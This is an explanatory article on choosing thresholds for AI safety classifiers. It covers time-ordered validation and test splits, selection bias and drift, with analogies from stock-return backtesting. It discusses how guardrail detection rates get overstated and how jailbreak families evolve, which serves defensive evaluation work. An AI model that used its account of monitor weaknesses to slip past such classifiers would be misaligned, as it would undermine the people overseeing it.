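# Time-ordered validation and test periods for tuning AI safety classifiers

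## Safety classifiers, thresholds and time-ordered splits

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that scores a request to an AI system, or the system's reply, for harm, so that the system can block the exchange or send it for a closer check. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the classifier acts. The threshold determines how many attacks get through and how many ordinary users are refused. Developers often choose it using a red-team set, a collection of prompts that people or programs wrote or found while trying to get harmful output, and then report results on that same set.

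People who forecast share prices or other time-ordered data have a standard precaution against this. They tune on a validation period and report results on a later, sealed test period. The test data influence no choices, and they score them only once, after fixing everything. Applying this precaution to safety classifiers takes some care about what counts as a choice and how much splitting by date can guarantee.

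### From a score to a block

The guardrail in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) works in a typical way. It converts a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. A small classifier turns the embedding into a probability of harm between 0 and 1, and the system compares that probability with the threshold. A threshold of 0.03 blocks more prompts, harmless ones included, while 0.50 raises fewer false alarms and may let some attacks pass. Ten invented prompts show the same effect:

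| Prompt | Kind | Score | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for bomb-making instructions | harmful | 0.97 | block | block |
| Phishing email in a bank's name | harmful | 0.88 | block | block |
| How to kill a frozen computer process | benign | 0.74 | block | block |
| Poison recipe framed as a scene in a novel | harmful | 0.66 | block | block |
| A stranger's home address, "for a delivery" | harmful | 0.55 | pass | block |
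| Which cleaning products never to mix | benign | 0.48 | pass | block |
| Malware split into innocent-looking coding steps | harmful | 0.35 | pass | pass |
| Homework on gas attacks in the First World War | benign | 0.22 | pass | pass |
| Plot summary of a crime film | benign | 0.09 | pass | pass |
| Recipe for lentil soup | benign | 0.03 | pass | pass |

The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share that it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that it flags. At a threshold of 0.60, the classifier flags 60% of the harmful requests and 20% of the benign ones. At 0.40, it flags 80% and 40%. Each pair of detection and false-positive rates is called an operating point. Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 stops the request for a stranger's address, but it also causes a refusal to someone who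 wants to clean a bathroom safely.

Many reports lead instead with the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random benign one. In the table, the harmful prompt scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84 at any threshold. The AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks requests. A report that gives only this number leaves out the operating point, which is the error rates that users and attackers face at the chosen threshold.

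The effect of changing a threshold depends heavily on the prompts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a range of thresholds for Jev, a hosted model that answers a yes-or-no question about an input with a probability. The choice of threshold mattered a good deal on some prompt sets, but prompts from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, scored so high that almost none were answered across a wide range of thresholds. A developer who tested on AdvBench alone would wrongly conclude that the threshold hardly matters. In the same study, the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged prompts that are truly harmful, was 0.60. That need not be the threshold that lets through the fewest harmful answers at a refusal rate users will accept.

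A threshold can be changed without retraining, as *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) points out for a detector that guards models handling both images and text. This makes it very easy to adjust the threshold after a glance at the results. A system can also act on a score without refusing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system built at Anthropic, in which a classifier that takes little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. The first classifier's threshold can therefore allow many more false positives than if it refused exchanges itself.

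### When the model itself refuses

Language models also decline requests with no classifier in front of them. Their refusal threshold, the point at which they decline, is implicit and results from training and instructions. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) treats a model's refusals as a single operating point, whereas a monitor that outputs a score has one for every threshold. Because a monitor could catch more harmful prompts simply by flagging more prompts overall, the paper sets the monitor's threshold so that it flags exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused. At that threshold, one kind of monitor caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals.

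Developers move this implicit threshold partly by changing the training mix. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes balancing adversarial prompts against borderline ones, which look dangerous but deserve an answer, and reports that smaller models needed a larger proportion of safety data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a small model, which gave the best results with two to three toxic prompts for each prompt that only seemed toxic. Trying each new ratio requires another training run. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training a model to begin every refusal with a special marker. The developer can then set an ordinary threshold on the marker's probability.

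Instructions do much the same job. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, borrowed two quantities from signal detection theory to separate a better eye for harm from a greater readiness to refuse. With H for the detection rate, FA for the false-positive rate, and z for the function that converts a rate into units of the standard normal curve, they are

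d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

A higher d′ means better separation of safe from unsafe requests, and a lower c means more refusals of both. In the table above, d′ is 1.10 at both thresholds while c falls from 0.29 to −0.29, as expected when only the threshold changes. Across 13 models, c averaged 0.302 with system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) that stressed refusal and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in every model. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. The study tested each of the ten open-weight models on 850 requests but each of the three frontier models on only 28 to 30, so the evidence is much firmer for the open-weight models.

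A result in *PsychoSafe* (2026) is consistent with this. One system prompt raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5% and refusals of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the same formulas, c falls from about 0.45 to −0.04 while d′ rises only from 1.34 to 1.50, so most of the apparent gain in safety comes from a lower threshold.

The best threshold also depends on the mix of prompts in the evaluation data. Suppose a developer must choose between thresholds of 0.60 and 0.40 by counting total errors. On the ten prompts they tie, at three errors each. If the number of benign prompts is doubled and their scores stay the same, 0.60 makes four errors and 0.40 makes five. Doubling the harmful prompts instead reverses those counts. The ratio of harmful requests to over-refusal tests (benign prompts that sound alarming) can therefore determine the threshold before anyone has discussed it.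 With no benign prompts, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

### Random and time-ordered splits

Machine learning developers divide data into three parts. They fit the model on the training data, use the validation data to choose among variants, settings and thresholds, and keep the test data for estimating how the finished system will perform. The choices to make on validation data include the wording of a system prompt and the mix of training data, since either can act as a threshold.

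Developers usually divide the data at random. In tenfold cross-validation, for example, the developer shuffles the data, cuts them into ten parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. A time-ordered split instead uses the oldest data for training, the next oldest for validation, and the newest for testing.

Random splits can give much higher scores than time-ordered ones. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) evaluated two well-known detectors of malicious Android apps on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Under tenfold cross-validation, the detectors reached F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of close variants, and a random split usually puts some member of each family in the training data, whereas a deployed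 detector faces families that did not exist when it was trained. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, presumably come in families too, since one successful template soon circulates in many rewordings.

A random split can make a model appear skilled even when there is nothing to predict. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, generated 3,000 days of purely random returns and used a model to predict the sum of the next 20 days. The model copied the outcome of the most similar day in its training data. Neighbouring days share most of their 20-day window, so after shuffling, the most similar day was often a neighbour with nearly the same outcome. Five shuffled folds gave a correlation of +0.32 between prediction and outcome, where the true value is zero. Five unshuffled blocks, which used just as much data from the future, gave +0.004. The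 false correlation came from how close in time the training examples were to the test examples.

The case for a time-ordered split depends on whether the data change over time. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) compared eleven ways of estimating a model's future error on 62 real series. On the 31 stationary series, whose statistical properties do not change over time, ordinary random cross-validation gave the closest estimates on average. On the other 31, it was among the worst, and methods that test on a later stretch of data did best. Over all the series, cross-validation tended to underestimate error, while the time-ordered methods tended to overestimate it. There is good reason to think that the data for safety classifiers do change, because, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, adversaries typically develop new attacks to get around defences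 that used to work.

### Walk-forward evaluation

A single test period may happen to be easy, so walk-forward evaluation repeats the sequence of training, validation and test while moving all three periods forward. Suppose a developer trains on January to April, tunes on May and tests on June. In the next round, the developer tunes on June and tests on July. With an expanding window, the training data now run from January to May. With a rolling window, which *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) calls a sliding window, they run from February to May. The expanding window keeps more data, which helps if old attacks keep coming back, but dropping old data helps if they have become misleading.

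*Calibration Bets on the Past* (2026), a study of financial forecasting models, uses a rolling window of whole years. To test on 2018, the models train on 2010 to 2016 and validate on 2017. The window then moves forward one year at a time until the test year is 2025. Two details are worth copying. The researchers chose their main settings once, on data ending in 2016, and kept them fixed for all eight rounds. They also assigned each example to a period by the date its outcome was known, rather than the date of the forecast. For a safety classifier, the equivalent is the date of the label. If reviewers need three weeks to decide that a request was harmful, the classifier could not have learned from it before then.

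Walk-forward evaluation limits how much data the first model can train on. Li proves that if no model trains on the future, the smallest share of the data used to train any model and the share used for testing cannot add up to more than one. Anyone who tests on the last 40% of a record must therefore start with a model trained on at most 60% of it. If a developer changes the recipe because of the average result and reruns all the rounds, every test month becomes a validation month, so some later period has to be kept out of the rounds entirely.

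### Selection, contamination and drift

A correctly computed test score can still be misleading, and the causes are easy to confuse because each usually makes the system look better than it is.

Selection means using the test data to choose a setting, such as a threshold. On the ten prompts, a threshold of 0.35 catches all five attacks and flags no more benign prompts than 0.40 does, but a developer who chooses 0.35 for that reason has little reason to expect perfect detection on the next ten. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists calibrating thresholds on test data among ten common pitfalls, and notes that a separate validation set is enough to avoid it. Test-set reuse, in which developers make new choices based on earlier results on the same set, is a slower form of the same error, and the bias grows with the number of variants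 they try.

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test data or on near copies of them. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and judged that contamination affected, or probably affected, 47 of them. They had no direct proof for 27 of the 47 but judged contamination probable, typically because the test set had been public before the model's training data were gathered. In their own experiment on detecting vulnerable code, leaking a fifth of the test data into training raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11.

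Drift is a change over time in the requests that a classifier receives. A score that was accurate when the developer measured it can become inaccurate as the requests change.

A sealed test period removes selection bias completely, provided that the developer scores it only once. It prevents contamination only if no copies of its prompts circulate. A prompt dated September may be a light rewording of one posted on forums in March, in which case the classifier has in effect trained on it. Once the developer publishes the September prompts, the next model may train on them directly. The sealed period also captures drift only up to its last day, so it doesn't measure performance on October's attacks.

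Selection, the error a sealed period removes best, may be the least serious of these. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) provides some evidence for this by comparing image classifiers' scores on two heavily reused test sets with their scores on newly collected images. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but the later models, which had had the most opportunity to overfit the old sets, extended their lead. The researchers therefore attributed the drop mainly to a difference between the old and new images. This finding may not carry over to safety classifiers, because their test sets are often smaller, developers tune a threshold as well as a model, and the people who write the prompts are trying to defeat the system.

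We therefore need evidence on how much a sealed test period would change the thresholds that developers choose and the rates they report. Red-team sets also pose a problem that has no close parallel in finance. They keep growing, often because somebody has found a prompt that gets past the current classifier, and developers then train on the new prompts. It is unclear whether such a set can serve as a test set at all.

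## Stock-return forecasting: a validation period followed by an untouched test period

Monthly stock returns are nearly unpredictable, so a forecaster who tests carelessly can easily mistake luck for skill. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) compared thirteen forecasting methods on nearly 30,000 US stocks and reserved half of a 60-year record for the final test. *Real Time ML* (2024) uses the same three-way division into training, validation and test periods on data from 1963 to 2019, with more than 18,000 signals.

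### Sixty years in three parts

The record runs from March 1957 to December 2016. Each method forecasts a stock's return for the coming month, over and above the risk-free rate, from as many as 920 predictors. These combine 94 characteristics of the company, such as its size and recent returns, with eight measures of the wider economy and a set of industry codes. The researchers refitted the models once a year. Each time, the training period grew by one year and the validation period, always twelve years long, moved forward by one:

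| Year forecast | Training | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1957–1974 | 1975–1986 |
| 1988 | 1957–1975 | 1976–1987 |
| 2016 | 1957–2003 | 2004–2015 |

Every test year except the last therefore becomes validation data for later models. This does no harm, because the model that produced the 1987 forecasts never used data from 1987. The coefficients are not fitted to the validation years, so those used for the 2016 forecasts come from data that end in 2003.

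The researchers used the validation period to choose how complex each model could be. For penalised regression, they tuned the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. For decision trees, they tuned settings such as the depth and number of trees. They stopped training each neural network when its error on the validation data began to rise. They fixed five neural network designs in advance, with one to five hidden layers, rather than tuning the design, and reported the results of all five.

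Their measure of accuracy is

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σr²,

where r is the actual excess return, r̂ is the forecast, and the sums run over every stock and month in the test period. Forecasting zero for everything gives an R² of zero. Ordinary regression on all 920 predictors managed −3.46%, which is far worse than making no forecast. Regression on three well-known predictors reached 0.16%, the tree methods 0.33% and 0.34%, and the neural networks between 0.33% and 0.40%, with the peak at three hidden layers.

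Forecasts with such small R² values can still make money. Gu and colleagues simulated a portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest neural-network forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. Its annualized Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) was 1.35, compared with 0.61 for the three-predictor regression. However, the choice of baseline affected R² more than the choice of method did. Even with an untouched test period, measuring against each stock's historical average return instead of zero would have inflated every method's R² by about three percentage points, more than seven times the best network's score.

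It also does not protect against hindsight in the choice of predictors. The 94 characteristics come from published research, much of which appeared during the test period. Growth in a company's assets, one of the more influential predictors, comes from a 2008 article, so a forecaster in 1987 would have had no particular reason to include it. Gu and colleagues presume that researchers tried many other predictors that failed and went unreported. A developer of a safety classifier would make the same mistake by adding a feature for a new style of jailbreak after reading about it during the test months.

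### Which scheme best predicts later error

Gu and colleagues avoided cross-validation to keep the data in time order. How much this improves the estimate of future error depends on how the data change over time.

Cerqueira and colleagues estimated a model's error using the first 70% of each series, then measured its actual error on the last 30%. They found that shuffled cross-validation did best on stationary series but badly on the others. The most accurate method overall was a repeated holdout, which trains on the 60% of the series just before a random point, tests on the next 10%, and does this ten times. A single held-out block at the end also did well on the real series, but it generally did worse than cross-validation on artificial stationary series of 200 values.

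Researchers cannot set the amount of change in a real series, so Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes*, simulated series in which each value depends on the previous few and the rule relating them slowly shifts. The study compared eight validation schemes over 1,000 simulated series of each kind. The table gives results for linear regression on series of 10,000 values. Each number is the average squared difference between the estimated and actual error, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. Blocked cross-validation divides the series into consecutive blocks without shuffling.

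| What changes over time | Shuffled cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Expanding window | Last tenth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.087 |
| Dependence on past values fades by 10% | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| Dependence jumps at random | 1.792 | 1.620 | 1.257 | 0.727 |
| Dependence rises and falls in cycles | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.301 | 0.487 |
| Average level jumps at random | 2.603 | 1.131 | 1.099 | 1.090 |
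| Size of the random shocks jumps | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.126 |

Cross-validation wins when nothing changes, when changes come in cycles, and when only the amount of noise varies. Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for the simplest case, in which each value depends only on the one before it. Let φₜ be the strength of that dependence in the middle of the training period, φᵥ its strength at the time of the test, and n the number of training observations. Leaving out a correction for change within the training period, the model's accuracy is

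R² ≈ φᵥ² − (φᵥ − φₜ)² − (1 − φₜ²)/n.

The squared difference is the error from drift, and the last term is the error from having limited data. If the dependence falls from 0.50 to 0.45, drift adds 0.0025 and limited data adds 0.75/n, so the two are equal at 300 observations. Drift is the main concern when there are many more observations than that, while with far fewer it makes sense to worry about wasting data. Shuffled cross-validation trains on nearly all the data, but it draws its test points from the same years as its training points, so it largely misses the drift that affects a real forecast. In the cyclical case, old patterns return, as old jailbreaks may, so old data remain a fair guide.

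The two studies seem to disagree about small samples, but both results can be right. With the 10% fade, Schnaubelt found that blocked cross-validation tended to do best on series shorter than about 2,000 values. Cerqueira and colleagues saw no noticeable effect when they varied the length from 100 to 3,000 values, but they did this on stationary series, where there is no drift to weigh against the shortage of data.

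Schnaubelt also ran the comparison on real shares, using companies in the S&P 500 between 1990 and 2015. Each of 1,000 trials used about five years of prices for 250 stocks, and a model predicted which stocks would beat the day's median return. All eight schemes made the models look more accurate than they were. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, shuffled cross-validation understated the error rate by 0.89 percentage points on average, and the best time-ordered scheme understated it by 0.17. Accuracy on this kind of task is typically around 54%, four points better than guessing, so an error of 0.89 points is about a fifth of the apparent skill.

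The effect may be smaller for safety classifiers, which sort requests into two classes rather than predict a quantity. In Schnaubelt's simulations, the gaps between validation schemes shrank when the model only had to predict up or down. The dependence had to fade by about 15% before time-ordered validation clearly helped, compared with 6% when the model predicted the value itself. The closest evidence on text comes from earlier work that Cerqueira and colleagues describe, on classifiers that judge the sentiment of tweets. In that work, the best form of cross-validation did about as well as time-ordered testing, although shuffled cross-validation did significantly worse than blocked cross-validation.

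An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right choice. Schnaubelt notes that a validation scheme that overestimates every candidate's performance equally will still pick the best one, and that selection suffers when estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. A developer choosing between two classifiers can therefore tolerate a bias that affects both equally, but one who needs a threshold that flags at most 1% of benign requests needs an accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. If the validation data understate that rate, the threshold will be too low, and real users will be refused more often than planned.

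### Finding a good strategy by chance

A backtest simulates how an investment strategy would have performed on past data. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how good the best backtest will look when none of the strategies works. If a researcher tries ten independent versions on one year of data, and all ten have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best will show a ratio of 1.57 on average. Seven on-off settings give 128 versions, and if these are independent, the expected best ratio is above 2.6.

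Luck is a less plausible explanation for a high ratio when there are more years of data. Seven independent tries are enough for an expected best ratio of 1 with two years of data, but it takes 45 with five years. By the same calculation, even a million tries on thirty years of data would give an expected best below 1. The 1.35 that Gu and colleagues report over thirty years is therefore much harder to attribute to luck than a 1.57 from a single year, at least if returns are roughly independent from one period to the next.

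Bailey and colleagues also give an example that resembles ordinary practice, in which they generated 1,000 days of prices as a random walk, so that no pattern existed, and searched for the best monthly trading rule. Each rule specified the day of the month to enter the market, how long to stay in, what loss to accept before getting out, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations was to enter on the eleventh business day and hold for four days. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave a less than 1% probability that its true ratio was below zero. The test was misleading because it assumed that only one rule had been tried.

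This is why they insist that researchers report the number of trials, which they think almost nobody does. A reader who sees only the winning rule cannot tell whether it beat two alternatives or 8,800.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, call holding out data unreliable for investment backtests because it takes no account of how many strategies the researcher tried first. This seems too strong for a test period that is used only once. In one of their own simulations from 2014, they picked the best of many random walks by its performance in the first half of the record. The winners had Sharpe ratios of 1.2 to 2.6 in that half, but ratios scattered around zero, from about −1.5 to 1.5, in the second. The held-out half was noisy, but it was not biased in the winner's favour, however many walks were tried.

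The objection does apply when researchers reuse the held-out data, publish only the projects that passed, or already know the history when they start, as everyone who works on old share prices does. Bailey and colleagues praise the way two researchers avoided this last problem, which was to present a strategy at a conference and announce that they would publish its results six months later, on prices that did not yet exist.

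### From share prices to harmful requests

A developer of safety classifiers can follow that example more easily than an investor can. New requests arrive every day, so the developer can fix the classifier and its threshold on the last day of May and test them on June's requests, which nobody could have seen beforehand. Keeping the periods in order is just as easy, as long as the developer makes every choice, including the categories of harm, before the test period starts.

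Counting trials takes more judgement. A hundred thresholds on one classifier amount to far fewer than a hundred independent trials, since neighbouring thresholds flag almost the same requests. Bailey and colleagues make the same point about related strategies. A useful report would give the number of training runs, data mixes and prompt wordings separately from the number of thresholds, along with how many times anyone had scored the test period.

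The comparison with finance is weakest for attacks. A share's return in 1990 does not depend on which model a researcher later fits to it, so replaying the record is a reasonable simulation. But the person who wrote a recorded jailbreak was facing a particular system, and might well have tried something else against a new classifier. Replaying the jailbreak tests how the new classifier handles attacks aimed at its predecessor. Walk-forward results on recorded attacks are therefore likely to overstate detection, even when the data are kept in time order.

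Bailey and colleagues show that when a strategy's performance tends to return to its average, the version that looked best in the past goes on to do worse than the others. Similarly, a classifier chosen for its past results could do worse than the alternatives if attackers abandon what it catches best and concentrate on what it misses.

The labels also differ. A share's return is a matter of record, but whether a request is harmful depends on a policy, and policies change. Suppose a company decides in July to allow detailed questions about drug doses. A classifier tuned in June will then have more false positives, even if neither the classifier nor the requests have changed. To separate this effect from real drift, the developer can label the validation and test periods under the same written policy and report the effect of any policy change separately.

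Gu and colleagues included every firm listed on the three main US exchanges, partly to avoid biases from selecting the sample. A red-team set, by contrast, contains what its contributors decided to try. If a team spends May on role-play prompts and June on requests in rare languages, the detection rate may fall sharply between validation and test even though real attackers have not changed their behavior. Besides dating each prompt, the developer needs to record who collected it and what they were asked to look for, and to compare detection rates within each source as well as across months.

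## An experiment on tuning with the test set

A developer who compares several versions of a classifier on one red-team set, then reports the winner's score on that set, will on average overstate its detection rate. A short calculation shows roughly by how much. The same effect occurs on a larger scale with trading rules, where someone who tries enough worthless ones will find one with an impressive record. In October 2026, three researchers at Delft University of Technology measured the effect in classifiers directly by deliberately tuning thousands of models on their test data, and found that it was real but mostly small.

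### How much the best score overstates

Suppose that all the variants of a classifier have the same true detection rate, p, and that the developer measures each of them on the same n harmful prompts. By chance, each measured rate will differ somewhat from p, with a standard error of

s = √[p(1 − p)/n].

If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of N measured rates exceeds p by about m × s on average, where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum is 1.54 for 10 draws, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the same formula for auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value the most, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

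In practice the errors are not independent, because the variants face the same prompts and tend to miss the same ones. Let ρ be the correlation between any two variants' errors. We can split each error into a part that all the variants share, with variance ρs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)s². The shared part moves every score up or down together, so it has no effect on which variant wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the separate parts produce a bias, which is therefore

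bias ≈ m × s × √(1 − ρ).

With 500 harmful prompts and a true detection rate of 90%, s is 1.34 percentage points. The measured detection rate of the best of 20 equally good variants will be about 2.5 points too high if the errors are independent, and 1.25 points too high if ρ is 0.75. Each variant misses about 50 prompts. Any two variants share about 39 of those misses if the correlation is 0.75, and about five if their errors are independent.

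The number of prompts affects the bias more than the number of variants does. Trying 1,000 independent variants instead of 20 raises the bias from 2.5 points to 4.3, while testing on 2,000 prompts instead of 500 halves it. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bias among equally good models shrinks with the square root of the number of test items, whatever the pattern of correlations.

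The bias is largest when the variants are equally good. Arbuzov's more general formula multiplies the independent-error bias by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences. If the variants' true scores vary about as much as the measurement error, λ is 0.5 and the bias falls from 2.5 points to 1.8. The winner is then truly better than the average variant by 1.8 points, so about half of its measured lead is real.

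### 36,000 models tuned both ways

Tuning on the test set is common, though textbooks forbid it. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) points out that the official test labels for well-known benchmarks are often secret, so researchers tune on the public validation data and report results on the same data. The paper studies how much this matters when everyone does it.

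The experiment used five benchmarks. Two were MNIST-1D, a simplified version of handwritten digit recognition, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The other three were language tasks. In RTE the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. The experiment ran eight model designs 30 times each on every benchmark.

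For each run, the researchers made a new random split of the data into training, validation and test sets, with the validation and test sets equal in size. They then drew 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the length of training and the random seed, and trained a model with each. They picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compared their test scores. In all, they trained 36,000 models, 7,200 per benchmark.

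The difference between the two test scores is a good measure of selection bias. The validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same pool, so neither is better for finding settings that truly work, and any extra accuracy the test-tuned model gets on the test set is, on average, due to luck. The table gives the results in percentage points of accuracy. Its last column applies the formula above to 30 equally good configurations with independent errors.

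| Benchmark | Test examples | Average gap | Range over eight designs | Average run-to-run standard deviation | Formula with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72–1.56 | 2.18 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26–2.81 | 2.26 | 4.2 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.34 | 2.7 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.88 | 1.8 |

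The gaps are about a quarter to a half of what the formula gives for independent errors. If all the configurations had been equally good, this would correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. But some of the shortfall must come from configurations that were worse than others. On CIFAR-10, the same configuration scored best on both the validation and test sets in nearly half the runs, so those runs had no gap.

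In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the average gap was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of accuracy. Four of the exceptions were on MRPC, and the fifth was a small language model on RTE. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the inflation is comparable to ordinary experimental noise. That holds for any single run, but averaging over many runs cancels the random ups and downs and leaves the selection bias, which always raises the measured accuracy.

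Tuning every model on the test set hardly changed the rankings. The order of the eight designs stayed the same on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbouring designs swapped places, and these pairs had been only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart. The best design remained the best on all five benchmarks. But when only one model had test-tuned settings and its rivals had validation-tuned ones, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival.

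Fregonara and colleagues note that random search draws each configuration independently of earlier test scores. Methods that use earlier results, including a person adjusting settings by hand, could produce larger gaps. They also note that the study covers only image and text classification, and that 30 runs per design is the minimum for their statistical comparison. When they repeated one MNIST-1D design with 100 configurations and 10,000 test examples, the gap again stayed small relative to the noise.

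They also rescored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 images that other researchers had collected to match the original. The test-tuned models averaged 86.12% and the validation-tuned ones 86.16%, so the advantage from test tuning had disappeared. Both groups scored nearly eight points lower than on the original images. The change in the data, which the collectors had tried to avoid, therefore lowered scores by more than sixty times as much as tuning on the test set had raised them.

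### Why reuse has done less harm than theory allows

Theoretical work on reused test sets is much more pessimistic, because it allows for an analyst who uses each exact score to design the next attempt and so gradually learns the quirks of the test data. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test examples, accuracy reached between 98.9% and 100%, which shows how much could be gained by learning those quirks. Tuning on the test set with 30 random configurations achieved less than a tenth of that possible gain.

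Two studies from 2019 had already suggested that ordinary research stays far from the worst case. In the ImageNet replication described earlier, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on new photographs, but the models kept their ranking. Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants could see their scores on a public leaderboard but the final ranking used separate data. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Entrants could adapt to the leaderboard, so this result complements the Delft experiment, which used random search.

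Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, discuss several explanations. One is that competing models make very similar predictions, which is the effect of a high ρ. Another is that a test with many categories gives an analyst less opportunity to overfit. This protection is weaker for safety classifiers, which usually have two categories, harmful and benign, than for ImageNet models, which have 1,000. The three language tasks in the Delft experiment have only two categories each, and two of them had the largest gaps, although they also had some of the smallest test sets.

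### Correcting the winner's score

A developer who has already reused a test set may be able to estimate the resulting bias and subtract it. Xu and colleagues do this for public leaderboards of language models. They draw a random sample of the test items, find the model that scores highest on that sample, and compare its score there with its score on the whole test. They repeat this thousands of times and average the excess, then scale it down because the samples are smaller than the full test. The result estimates the winner's bias. The samples must be smaller because, with full-size ones, chance gaps between equally good models would be as large as the noise from resampling, making the estimate unreliable.

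The snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, contained 173 entries, two of which tied for first place at 79.2%. The correction lowers both scores to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest for a test with only 50 items.

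Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking the models on half of each test and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 2.38 points to 0.73. It does not address contamination or developers who adapt their models to the test, and it can also overcorrect. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, found that corrections based on very small resamples can turn an upward bias into a downward one when the candidates are nearly tied. It also found that correction is usually unnecessary when one candidate is clearly best.

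*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a different correction for developers who search for the best prompt. The method fixes a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two, using one half to weight the prompts and the other to score them. Across 176 combinations of subject, search method, model and budget, the best prompt's uncorrected score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

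However, most of that difference comes from how the reference value is defined, not from selection bias. The reference value describes a system that picks among the shortlisted prompts at random, according to their weights, and in these experiments the weights were almost equal. Prompts that scored 30% and 35% would have weights only 5% apart. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average error was 0.22 points for reporting the best score and 0.24 for their own method. Their experiments are therefore weak evidence that the winner's curse does much harm in prompt tuning.

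Holding out data also leaves fewer prompts for the final estimate. Suppose the developer chooses among the 20 equally good classifiers, with ρ at 0.75, on 250 of the 500 prompts and reports the winner's result on the other 250. The bias disappears, but the standard error rises to 1.90 points. Choosing and reporting on all 500 gives a typical error of about 1.74 points, including the bias. Splitting a small set can therefore make the estimate slightly less accurate, although it no longer tends to overstate safety. A sealed test period avoids this trade-off if it uses new prompts, since the developer can still tune on all of the old ones.

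### Agents that tune against a benchmark

AI agents can now run hundreds of tuning experiments without a person, and unlike random search, they respond to every result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus eight machine learning tasks, from predicting incomes to training a small language model. The agents edited the training code, trained a model, saw its validation score and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds. The researchers hid another set of data from the agents and used it only to check the results afterwards. Scores on the validation and hidden data stayed close on all eight tasks.

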